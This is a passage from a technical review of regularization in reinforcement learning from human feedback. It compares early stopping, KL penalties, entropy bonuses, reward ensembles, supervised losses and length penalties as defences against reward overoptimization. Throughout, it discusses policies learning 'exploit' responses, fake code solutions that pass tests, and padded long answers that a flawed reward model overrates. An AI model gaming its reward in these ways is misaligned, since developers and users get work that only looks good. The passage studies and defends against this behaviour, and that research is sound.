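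If the overlap held in general, developers who could stop training at the right time would not need the penalty. Developers are divided in practice. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large runs with rule-based rewards that succeeded without a penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the KL penalty is still the most popular regularizer in 2026, and that researchers often use others to stabilize an experiment and then drop them from the next version.

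### When stopping and a KL penalty are identical

For one training rule, the view is exactly right. At each step, multiply the probability of every response by exp(η · r(y)), where η is the step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. After t steps the policy is

π_t(y) = π₀(y) · exp(η · t · r(y)) / Z

This is the KL optimum with β = 1/(ηt), so stopping unpenalized training after t steps gives the same policy as training to convergence with that penalty. As t increases, unpenalized training passes through the optima for weaker and weaker penalties.

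This rule, known as multiplicative weights, is the same as natural policy gradient when the policy has a separate adjustable weight for every action, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) explains. Natural policy gradient is gradient ascent that measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves a continuous-time version for problems in which each action affects later ones. It shows that the optimal policies for penalty strength 1/t lie on the path that natural gradient takes when it maximizes the unpenalized reward.

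Adding a KL penalty to the multiplicative rule does not change the route. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives the penalized update, which for a single response is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(βη) · π_t(y)^(1−βη) · exp(η · r(y))

If the reward is fixed and training starts from the reference model, every policy still has the form π₀(y) · exp(c · r(y)) / Z. Without the penalty, c equals ηt and grows without limit. With it,

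c = (1 − (1 − βη)^t) / β

which approaches 1/β ever more slowly. The penalty slows the policy down and sets a point that it cannot pass.

In the earlier example with a helpful, a bland and an exploiting response, the true reward peaks at 0.67, where β = 1.45. With a step size of 0.1, unpenalized training reaches this peak in seven steps. A penalty of strength 0.5 delays the peak by only about one step, and the policy then continues towards the optimum for β = 0.5, where the true reward is 0.05. A penalty of strength 1.45 would hold the policy at the peak however long training continued. So even in the exact case, a penalty has the practical advantage that the developer doesn't have to time the stop, but choosing β is as hard as choosing when to stop.

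### How ordinary training leaves the route

PPO and many other algorithms for language models build on REINFORCE, which moves the parameters directly along the gradient of the average reward. Suppose again that each response has its own adjustable weight, and that a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weight. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the rate at which plain gradient ascent changes each weight:

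π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

Multiplicative updates have the same formula without the factor π(y). That factor makes plain gradient ascent slow to change the weights of rare responses, even those with high rewards.

In the three-response example, the exploit starts with probability 0.01. Under multiplicative updates, its probability at first grows about six times as fast, relative to its current size, as that of the helpful response. Under plain gradient ascent, the exploit's probability at first falls to about 0.005 because the weight of the helpful response rises much faster. The true reward climbs to 0.97 before the exploit becomes the most likely response.

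At that peak, the policy is about 0.44 nats from the reference model and has a proxy reward of 1.00. The KL optimum at the same distance has a higher proxy reward, 1.20, but a true reward of only 0.55. A plain gradient run with the matching penalty, β = 0.76, would end at this optimum if it continued long enough, because the policy learns the exploit more slowly and needs the extra steps to learn it fully.

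The example reproduces the higher proxy reward that Gao and colleagues measured in penalized runs, but not the overlap in true reward. The multiplicative rule predicts overlap in both, so it misses the difference in proxy reward. Neither case explains why the true rewards agree when the proxy rewards do not. Real training is more complicated than either case because responses share parameters, so a change to one also changes others.

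Slow learning of rare responses is a drawback when the neglected response is the best one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the initial model produces the best response at least a sixth of the time. REINFORCE still drives that response's probability close to zero, while the average reward keeps rising. Training then stalls, and the number of steps it needs to recover grows exponentially as the developer requires a policy closer to the optimum.

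The result assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the collapse, and a KL penalty to the initial model does not prevent it. A penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy pulls the policy back strongly only after the probability of the highest-reward response has collapsed. Multiplicative updates can't cause this collapse because they never lower that probability. Huang and colleagues avoid it by periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares this method with a falling β.

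### How close stopping comes to a penalty in least squares

Statisticians have answered the same question precisely in a simpler setting, least squares, which fits a linear model to noisy data by minimizing the squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which corresponds to the KL penalty. Early stopping instead starts gradient descent with all coefficients at zero and stops it at time t.

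Early stopping and ridge regression both shrink the full least-squares solution towards zero, by an amount that depends on the direction. The curvature s of a direction measures how strongly the data determine the fit there. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares the two methods by setting the ridge penalty λ to 1/t, where t is the training time. In a direction with curvature s, early stopping then keeps a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the full solution, and ridge regression keeps s/(s + 1/t).

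| ts | Fraction kept by stopping | Fraction kept by ridge | Penalty that would reproduce stopping, as a multiple of ridge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.0005 |

Both methods hardly move in directions that the data barely determine and fit well-determined directions almost fully. They differ most in between, and no formula for λ in terms of t makes them agree in every direction. The last column comes from another result in the same paper, that a stopped solution is always the exact minimum of some penalized problem. The penalty in a direction of curvature s is s/(exp(ts) − 1), so its shape depends on the data, while ridge regression has the constant 1/t in every direction.

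Ali and colleagues also prove that the risk of stopping at time t, meaning the expected squared error of the estimated coefficients, is at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. The bound holds for every t and any set of input features. The proof splits the risk into bias, the error from shrinking too much, and variance, the error from fitting noise. Stopping never has more bias than ridge regression, since it always shrinks less. It keeps at most 1.2985 times as much of the full solution as ridge regression does, so its variance is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times as large.

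The gap narrows if both methods are perfectly tuned. The risk of the best stopping time is then between 1 and 1.22 times that of the best ridge penalty, averaged over true coefficients with no preferred direction. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 features, the lowest risks of the two methods differed by 0.4%. Pairing solutions by the size of their coefficients, instead of setting λ = 1/t, kept the risks within 0.5% of each other along the whole path. This pairing most resembles the plots of Gao and colleagues, because KL divergence also measures distance from the starting point. It makes their overlapping curves less surprising, since two different paths can have nearly the same accuracy at equal distances.

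However, the risk in least squares comes from random noise in the data, and the theory assumes the linear model is correct. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to systematic errors on unfamiliar responses. The 1.69 bound doesn't cover such errors, so least squares supports the view only by analogy.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Early stopping is useful only if the developer knows when to stop. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that provably stops training before the true reward falls, provided the developer can bound the proxy's error.

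They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. For a language model that gives one complete response, this is the list of response probabilities. The average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function has a fixed direction of improvement. The angle between two of these directions measures how much the rewards disagree. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Training at first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between them is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a side of the region, it has to move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

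The rule follows from this geometry. Suppose the developer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · (size of the proxy reward)

The left side measures how closely the current direction follows the proxy. Once it falls below the right side, further training would lower at least one possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. For θ = 30 degrees, training stops when a step gains less than half as much proxy reward as a step of the same length straight in the proxy's direction.

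The rule was tested on small simulated problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random decision problems with up to 512 states. Pairing true and proxy rewards at various angles to each other gave 30,400 data points. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. With it, the true reward never fell.

The guarantee reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the kind and size of the problem. The rule stops when a single possible true reward would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the developer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

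These tests can't show that stopping and penalties are equivalent, because they assume something close to that equivalence. The researchers couldn't feasibly compute the exact path of steepest ascent, so they used a series of policies with steadily weaker regularization. One of their two methods took the optimal policies for a shrinking entropy bonus. "Stopping" in these tests therefore meant choosing a regularization strength. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the best worst-case policy overall maximizes the proxy reward minus a particular penalty. This counts against the view, because their stopping rule finds the best worst-case policy on one path, and the best one overall need not lie on that path.

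Neither θ nor the distance moved is easy to measure for a language model. The researchers suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward, and estimating the frequencies from samples, though sampling may take a lot of compute and give noisy estimates.

### Stopping on a held-out signal

Developers can also decide when to stop training based on evidence that isn't used in training, such as human ratings of sampled responses or a second reward model fitted to different comparisons. A KL penalty depends only on the probabilities of the policy and the reference model, so it doesn't measure whether responses have become worse.

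When the second reward model is used only to choose among a few dozen saved versions of the policy, its errors can lead to a poor choice, but training does not push the policy towards exploiting them. If the second model were added to the training reward, the policy would learn to exploit the errors of both models together.

A defender of the view can reply that a developer could also use the held-out signal to set the penalty, by training several policies with different values of β and keeping the one that the signal rates highest. This takes several runs instead of one but uses the same information. The reply is sound for a penalty tuned this way. It doesn't help a developer who fixes β in advance, and it implies that the protection comes partly from the held-out signal.

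The proxy reward is a poor signal for when to stop training. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested constrained PPO. This earlier method finds by experiment the proxy reward at which overoptimization seems to begin, then tries to keep the policy's proxy reward below that level. The proxy reward stayed near the limit, as intended, but the true reward kept changing. If training could follow only one path, each proxy reward would correspond to one policy, and holding the proxy reward steady would have held the true reward steady too.

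### Penalties that no stopping time can match

A penalty on particular responses can produce a higher true reward than stopping early can. In the three-response example, a penalty of 2 on the exploit gives a true reward of 0.89 at β = 0.5. Without that penalty, the true reward never exceeds 0.67 on the multiplicative route.

Dai and colleagues built a penalty of this kind for language models in their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO). They assume that a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to its training data. They train the reward model both to score the responses in that data and to predict each next token in them. A token is unsupported if the model predicts that it would not occur at that point in the training data. During reinforcement learning, BSPO assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and aims to leave the values of all other tokens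 unchanged.

The paper tested the assumption by comparing the proxy's preferences with those of a gold model. The two agreed on 76% of comparisons involving supported responses, about the same as on the proxy's test data. For responses with unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58%, not far above chance. In ordinary training, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as overoptimization set in.

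The main experiment used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter policy. With BSPO, the true reward kept rising for all three proxies. When the researchers tried KL penalties of several strengths instead, those runs overoptimized at fairly small KL divergences, while BSPO's true reward was still rising at larger ones. Their explanation is that the region near the reference model differs from the region where the reward model is accurate, so a policy can move far from the reference model and still give responses that the reward model can score accurately.

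This result is compatible with the experiment by Gao and colleagues, because all KL penalties could share one true-reward curve while BSPO follows a better one. But it contradicts the claim that every penalty only makes training stop sooner, since stopping an ordinary run earlier can't make true reward rise at a KL divergence where that run's true reward is already falling. The evidence comes from one team and one gold model, and Dai and colleagues note that human preferences vary more than a model's scores. They also assume a well-trained reward model, so BSPO offers no protection against errors on familiar responses.

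Early stopping and KL penalties are the only regularizers that are the same in any of the four senses, and they are the same in only one. They reach the same true reward at the same KL, though the evidence is mainly one experiment by Gao and colleagues, who consider the result sensitive to hyperparameters. The two methods have different optima, because an unpenalized run that never stopped would end at the highest-scoring responses. They would follow the same training path under multiplicative updates, but ordinary training does not use those. Gao and colleagues did not compare the responses on which stopped and penalized models fail, but the models' proxy rewards differ, so they cannot be giving the same responses equally often.

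## The view that every method is caution about errors in the reward

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues ends training as soon as any plausible true reward would start to fall. A third unifying view extends this idea to all the regularizers. A developer who doesn't know the proxy's errors should prefer a policy that does well even if those errors are as damaging as possible. On this view, every regularizer makes training favor such a policy, and regularizers differ only in which errors they allow for. This has been proved for KL penalties, and the result leads to a lower bound on the true reward.

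### The adversary behind a KL penalty

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe regularized training as a game. The developer picks a policy. An imagined adversary then changes the reward of each response from r(y) to r(y) − Δ(y), choosing the changes that make the policy's average reward as low as possible. The changes must stay within a budget:

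E₀[exp(Δ(y)/β)] ≤ 1

Here E₀ is the average over the reference model's responses. Cutting a response's reward uses up budget. The amount used grows exponentially with the size of the cut and is proportional to how often the reference model gives the response, so cuts to rare responses use little. Raising the reward of other responses frees up some budget.

The penalized objective is exactly what the policy earns against this adversary:

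E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀) = minimum of E[r(y) − Δ(y)] over all changes within the budget

To see why, take any change Δ and write

E[Δ(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀) = β · E[log(π₀(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) / π(y))]

The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Averaged over the policy's responses, the ratio inside the logarithm is at most E₀[exp(Δ(y)/β)], which the budget keeps at or below 1. The right-hand side is therefore zero or negative, and no change within the budget can cost the policy more than β · KL(π, π₀). One change costs exactly that much:

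Δ(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The worst case lowers the reward for every response that training has made more common and raises it for every response that training has made rarer.

In the earlier example, moving to the optimal policy at β = 1 changes the probabilities of the helpful, bland and exploiting responses from 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. The worst-case change in reward lowers the helpful response's reward by 0.20 and the exploiting response's by 2.20, and raises the bland response's by 0.80, so all three end up with a reward of 0.80. The rewards become equal at every KL optimum, because substituting the formula for the optimal policy gives Δ(y) = r(y) − β · log Z, and subtracting this from r(y) leaves β · log Z for every response. After the adversary's change, no response is better for the policy than any other. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference, after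 a standard property of equilibria in game theory.

Indifference also means that the worst-case change is the proxy reward minus a constant, which does not match the proxy's real errors. In the example, those errors are 0 for the helpful and bland responses and 4 for the exploit. A KL penalty guards against error in every proxy preference in proportion to its size, but contains no information about which preferences are wrong.

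The penalty strength β sets how much the adversary can cut rewards. As β approaches zero, the budget allows no cuts. As β grows, the budget loosens toward requiring only that the average cut over the reference model's responses be at most zero, so a large cut to a rare response uses almost none of it. At any β, the cut to a response with reference probability p can't exceed β · log(1/p). With β = 0.1, the limit is 1.4 for a response that the reference model gives once in a million samples.

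### Entropy bonuses and a dispute about a constant

An entropy bonus of strength α equals a KL penalty to the uniform distribution plus a constant, α · log N, where N is the number of possible responses. The same game therefore applies, with the uniform distribution as the reference. The constant doesn't affect the policy, but it has led to disagreement about what the bonus protects against.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had earlier proved a version of the duality for entropy bonuses, with robot control in mind. They left the constant in the objective, which changes the budget to

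sum over all responses of exp(Δ(y)/α) ≤ 1

No term in this sum can be larger than 1, so Δ(y) is never positive and the adversary can only raise rewards. The set of possible rewards also excludes the original reward, because with Δ = 0 the sum is N. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine find that a larger entropy bonus makes the set smaller and the policy therefore less robust, which they call somewhat surprising.

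Brekelmans and colleagues reject both conclusions and trace them to the missing constant. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, two actions have rewards 2 and 1, and α = 1. The optimal policy takes the better action 73% of the time. Under Eysenbach and Levine's budget, the worst case raises both rewards to 2.31, so the policy does better than it would under the original reward. Subtracting the constant, log 2, makes both rewards 1.62, a cut of 0.38 for the better action and an increase of 0.62 for the worse one. After the correction, the original reward belongs to the set, and the set grows with the strength of the bonus.

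The two versions are the same inequality with α · log N moved from one side to the other, so the dispute doesn't affect how well any policy performs. But Brekelmans and colleagues' version is more useful, because a developer wants to know how much reward is left if some scores turn out to be too high. Eysenbach and Levine's experiments also fit that version better. When they displaced the puck partway through a simulated pushing task, only the policy trained with the largest entropy bonus coped with large displacements.

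Their direct test of reward errors is weaker evidence. They scored policies on four simulated control tasks by the worst-case reward, r − log π, and only entropy-regularized training did well. The average of r − log π is the average reward plus the entropy, which is what this training maximizes.

For language models, a KL penalty to the reference model guards most against reward errors on unfamiliar text, because the adversary can make large reward cuts there while being penalized little. An entropy bonus uses a uniform reference, so a cut of a given size is penalized equally for an ordinary answer and for gibberish.

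### A lower bound on the true reward

The proxy's real errors need not fit the budget, but a small adjustment extends the result to them. Let R(y) be the true reward and e(y) = r(y) − R(y) the amount by which the proxy overrates a response. Subtract the constant β · log E₀[exp(e(y)/β)] from every error. The shifted errors fit the budget exactly, so their average over the policy's responses is at most β · KL(π, π₀). Rearranging gives

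E[R(y)] ≥ E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀) − β · log E₀[exp(e(y)/β)]

The first two terms on the right are the training objective, and the last term doesn't depend on the policy. Training with a KL penalty therefore raises a lower bound on the true reward. This is the best argument for the view. The inequality holds for every policy, whichever algorithm produced it and whether or not training has converged.

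The table gives the terms for the three-response example at the optimal policy for each β.

| Penalty strength | Proxy reward minus penalty | Error term | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 4 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| β = 1.45 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| β = 1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.71 | −0.62 | 0.05 |

The guarantee is highest near β = 4, where it is 0.60, barely above the reference model's 0.59. The true reward peaks at a much weaker penalty, so a developer who tuned β to maximize the guarantee would lose about half the available improvement. In practice, no one can compute the guarantee without knowing the errors in the reward.

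The error term is small when the reference model rarely gives responses that the proxy badly overrates. How rare they must be depends on β. An overestimate of size e that occurs with probability p adds roughly p · exp(e/β) to the exponential average, so its effect is small only if p is far below exp(−e/β). At β = 1, an overestimate of 4 must be much rarer than one response in 55. At β = 0.1, an overestimate of 1 must be much rarer than one in 22,000, and an overestimate of 2 much rarer than one in 485 million. Overrating every response by the same amount also increases the term, but this is harmless because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

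For some errors, the term has a simple limit. Suppose that the errors on the reference model's responses average zero and are sub-Gaussian, which means that their exponential averages are no larger than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The error term is then at most σ²/(2β). The inequality holds at any β, including values that the developer didn't train with, and the best choice for a given KL divergence shows that errors account for at most

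σ · √(2 · KL(π, π₀))

of the average proxy reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the corresponding limit for the reward itself. If a reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, no training algorithm can increase it by more than this amount, with the reward's own σ in the formula. Mroueh also shows that overestimation by the proxy reduces the gain in true reward.

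If the proxy reward is normally distributed, it rises by exactly that maximum on the frontier that Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe. So if the errors have a smaller σ than the proxy reward, the true reward on the frontier never drops below its starting value. But for the heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), the exponential average is infinite, so the guarantee gives no finite bound at any β.

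### Caution with a reward ensemble

The same mathematics applies to an ensemble if the adversary picks among reward models instead of changing the rewards of responses. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution that developers can estimate from the ensemble's scores. The adversary replaces this distribution with a more pessimistic one and pays τ for every nat of KL divergence between the two. The worst case is an effective reward of

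−τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)]

where the average is over the ensemble's scores for that one response. Training then uses the effective reward in place of the proxy.

The usual rules for combining scores are special cases of this formula. When τ is very large, the adversary barely changes the weights, and the effective reward approaches the mean of the scores. When τ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus 1/(2τ) times the variance, which is uncertainty-weighted optimization with a variance weight of λ = 1/(2τ).

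Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with a ten-member ensemble in which eight members score a suspect response highly and two don't. If the eight each give it a 3 and the other two give it a 0, the mean is 2.4 and the minimum is 0.

| τ | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −4.80 |

The variance rule is a good approximation when τ is large. When τ is small, it gives a value far below the lowest score from any member, which no weighted average of the members' scores could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything more detailed than a variance. With five members, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

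They set τ equal to the KL penalty strength β for simplicity, which leaves no extra coefficient to tune, but they say that the two play different roles and need not be equal. Raising β makes training more cautious, while raising τ makes it less cautious because it moves the effective reward towards the mean. If a developer ties them together, which the mathematics doesn't require, doubling β strengthens the KL penalty but halves the weight on the ensemble's disagreement.

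The paper also undermines the idea that a KL penalty already implies caution about uncertain rewards. On the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues, the natural way to handle an uncertain reward is to average the strength of the evidence, exp(r/β), over the possible rewards. Hahami and colleagues show that this gives an effective reward of

β · log E[exp(r/β)]

which is never below the mean. For normally distributed scores, it adds the variance divided by 2β, where the cautious rule subtracts it. Two policies could therefore have the same KL penalty and the same ensemble, yet one would seek out the responses on which the members disagree and the other would avoid them. The developer has to choose caution separately.

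The argument is theoretical, and the effective reward is only as good as the distribution it is computed from. An ordinary reward model gives a single score with no measure of uncertainty. Comparison data also leave out some of the uncertainty, since a pair on which 51% of people would agree gets the same kind of label as a pair on which 99% would.

### How imitating good responses can act as an adversary

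Developers often add a supervised loss to preference training. This loss is the average of −log π(y) over a set of example responses, and minimizing it trains the model to imitate them. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) connect the loss to reward errors by deriving it from a game against an adversary, although it looks like an unrelated practical fix.

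In their game, the adversary picks a whole reward model. It tries to give the policy's responses a low reward relative to those of a fixed baseline policy, but it is penalized for any misfit to the human comparisons. A coefficient η sets the weight on the low reward. The adversary can't lower a good response's reward without a large misfit where the comparisons show clearly which responses are better, but it can lower the reward almost freely where they contain nothing similar. The baseline is necessary because comparisons only give information about differences between rewards.

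Solving this game directly would be hard, since every candidate policy faces a different reward model. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the adversary can move first without changing the answer. The best reply to a fixed reward model is then the KL optimum. Rewriting the reward in terms of this policy, as DPO does, leaves a single loss to minimize:

DPO loss + η · β · (average of −log π(y) over the baseline's responses)

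The second term, the supervised loss, has the same effect as the adversary because in DPO the policy is also the reward model. Making the baseline's responses more probable raises their implied reward relative to that of all other responses, including those that no comparison covers.

Ordinary DPO already contains a KL penalty, but Liu and colleagues argue that it isn't enough. The DPO loss for each comparison depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 3, the loss improves, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the comparison. Changing β only rescales the gradient from each comparison, while the supervised term changes its direction by raising the probability of the baseline's responses.

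They prove that the resulting policy's true reward falls short of any chosen competitor's by at most an amount that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The comparisons must cover the competitor's responses well, but needn't cover bad responses. The reward model must also be able to represent the true reward. The bound contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the range of possible rewards. This factor is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the result is better evidence for how the shortfall shrinks than for how large it is. The condition for letting the adversary move first holds for some reward models, such as linear ones, but may not hold for neural networks.

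Liu and colleagues tested the loss on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, using the preferred responses in the comparisons as the baseline. The probability of those responses fell substantially during ordinary DPO, and the supervised term greatly reduced the fall. GPT-4 preferred the new models to the DPO models in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but on only 150 prompts each, so chance could explain the margins. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. The gains are consistent but small, and the experiments have no gold model, so they show that the probability of good responses fell less, but not that true reward peaked higher.

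Apart from a constant, the supervised loss is a KL penalty with the two distributions swapped. It penalizes KL(baseline, π), which averages over the baseline's responses, while the usual penalty averages over the policy's. Suppose the baseline is the reference model, and training moves 1% of the policy's probability to an exploit with a reference probability of one in a million. The usual KL divergence is then 0.08 nats, or 0.22 nats if the exploit is a million times rarer still. The swapped divergence is 0.01 nats in both cases. The supervised loss protects good responses from being forgotten, but a new exploit barely raises it until the exploit displaces a large share of those responses.

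The designer can also choose the sign of such a term. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method that adds a swapped KL term for a "calibration" policy to DPO. The term pulls the model towards the calibration policy when the comparisons are fixed in advance, but pushes the model away from it to encourage exploration when training collects new comparisons.

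### Which errors each method guards against

Like folding, the description in terms of an adversary fits almost anything. Subtracting a length penalty of λ per token from the proxy gives the worst case over all rewards that fall below the proxy by at most λ per token. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any set of possible true rewards, there is a reward for which training with an entropy bonus finds the best worst-case policy. Their proof uses the logarithm of that policy as the reward, so a developer would already need to know the policy. Showing that a method is a form of pessimism, as Miao and colleagues do for the IBL penalty, is therefore of little use unless we know which errors the method is pessimistic about.

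A KL penalty guards against every error within its budget, whether or not anyone suspects it, while an ensemble guards only against errors on which its members disagree. If all members give a response the same score, the effective reward is that score at every τ, and the minimum, the mean and the variance rule all give the same score too. More generally, the effective reward is never below the lowest score, so if every member overrates a response by at least 2, the effective reward is also at least 2 too high.

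The three-response example shows the effect on training. Suppose β = 0.5 and five reward models agree on the helpful and bland responses. If all five give the exploit a score of 3, the true reward after training is 0.05, the same as with a single model. If one of the five gives the exploit its true reward of −1, taking the mean raises the true reward after training to 0.64, and taking the minimum raises it to 0.92. The minimum helps even if only one model scores the exploit lower, but it has no effect if all five make the same error. Later experiments measure how often each case occurs.

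The KL penalty's wider coverage means it can also hold back good responses. If the third response were an unusually good answer that deserved its score of 3, rather than an exploit, the penalty would hold it back just as strongly, because the calculation uses only the proxy reward and the reference model's probabilities. An ensemble whose members agreed on the score would not hold it back. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes a similar criticism when it calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing it.

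In a parallel case from robot control, two bonuses share even more of their mathematics. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual entropy bonus, which spreads out the choice of action in each situation, with a bonus for spreading visits over many situations. Both correspond to an adversary with a budget of the same form. But the worst case for the usual bonus depends only on how likely each action is in the current situation, while the worst case for the other depends on which situations the policy tends to visit overall. In a simulated manipulation task, policies trained with the usual bonus varied their movements around a single route and could fail badly when an obstacle blocked it. Policies trained with the other bonus often went around the obstacle.

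A KL penalty and an ensemble can both fail to correct the same error. The fake solutions in the earlier coding example, which make up 10% of the reference model's responses, earn a reward of 1 instead of 0. At β = 0.1, the KL adversary can cut the reward of such a common response by at most 0.1 · log 10, or 0.23, which is far less than the error of 1. An ensemble would help only if some member gave fake solutions a low reward. If every member relied on the same passing tests, adding members would leave the effective reward at 1.

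## The view that the methods differ because they use different information

A rule against fake solutions would correct the error that a KL penalty and an ensemble both leave in place, because its writer knew that code can pass its tests without solving the problem. This suggests an argument against all three unifying views, which is that regularizers can have the same algebraic form and still use different information about the reward's errors. A KL penalty uses only the reference model's probability for each response. A length penalty is based on the belief that the reward model overrates long responses, and a cheating detector is based on a description of cheating.

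The three-response example shows how much such information can help. Its third response has a proxy reward of 3 but is an exploit with a true reward of −1. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the response is a brilliant answer with a true reward of 3. The proxy rewards and the reference probabilities are the same in both cases, so a method that uses nothing else must produce the same policy in both. The third response then has an average true reward of 1, the same as the helpful response, and no single policy can average more than 1. A developer who could tell the cases apart would choose the helpful response when the third is an exploit and the third when it is brilliant, for an average of 2.

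A fixed penalty on known exploits can still be expressed as a change to the reference distribution that makes those responses rarer, but the developer has to know which responses they are before making that change.

### How reward models come to favour long responses

Length bias is a well-studied reward error. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on three sets of preference data: WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with computer-generated preferences). The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

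To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how far the reward rose within each bin. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from moving to longer bins. Stack's figure may be higher because its responses started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

The comparisons favour longer responses only slightly, yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. A weak preference can produce a strong correlation because length is much easier to learn than quality. A reward model that learned only that the longer response wins 55% of the time would score responses by length alone.

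When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the reward's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Adding comparisons in which the rejected response was a good answer to a different prompt worked better. It cut the correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy, perhaps because length doesn't help a model recognize an answer to the wrong question.

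They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

1 − | |y|/L − 1 |

This reward is highest when a response has exactly L tokens. Simulated judges preferred the policy trained on it to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges may favour length, but that can't fully explain these results, because without the KL penalty the length-only policy wrote longer responses on WebGPT and RLCD and won only 53% and 51% of comparisons.

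Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, which is unlikely under the reference model, and so forced the policy to reach the target length with more descriptive text. If so, the two terms worked together because they contained different information. Only the KL penalty, through the reference model, contained information about what ordinary text looks like.

### Penalizing length directly

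The length penalty that Singhal and colleagues tested adds a term to the reward:

r(x, y) + (1 − |y|/N) · σ

Here N is a length that responses should not exceed, and σ is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the rewards. Each extra token therefore lowers the reward by σ/N. Training with this penalty never raised the reward on WebGPT or Stack. It succeeded on RLCD, where the penalty can be compared with a KL penalty of three times the usual strength.

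| RLCD run | Average tokens | Proxy reward | Wins against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 94 | 5.50 | – |
| Length penalty | 72 | 5.20 | 44% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 97 | 5.20 | 43% |

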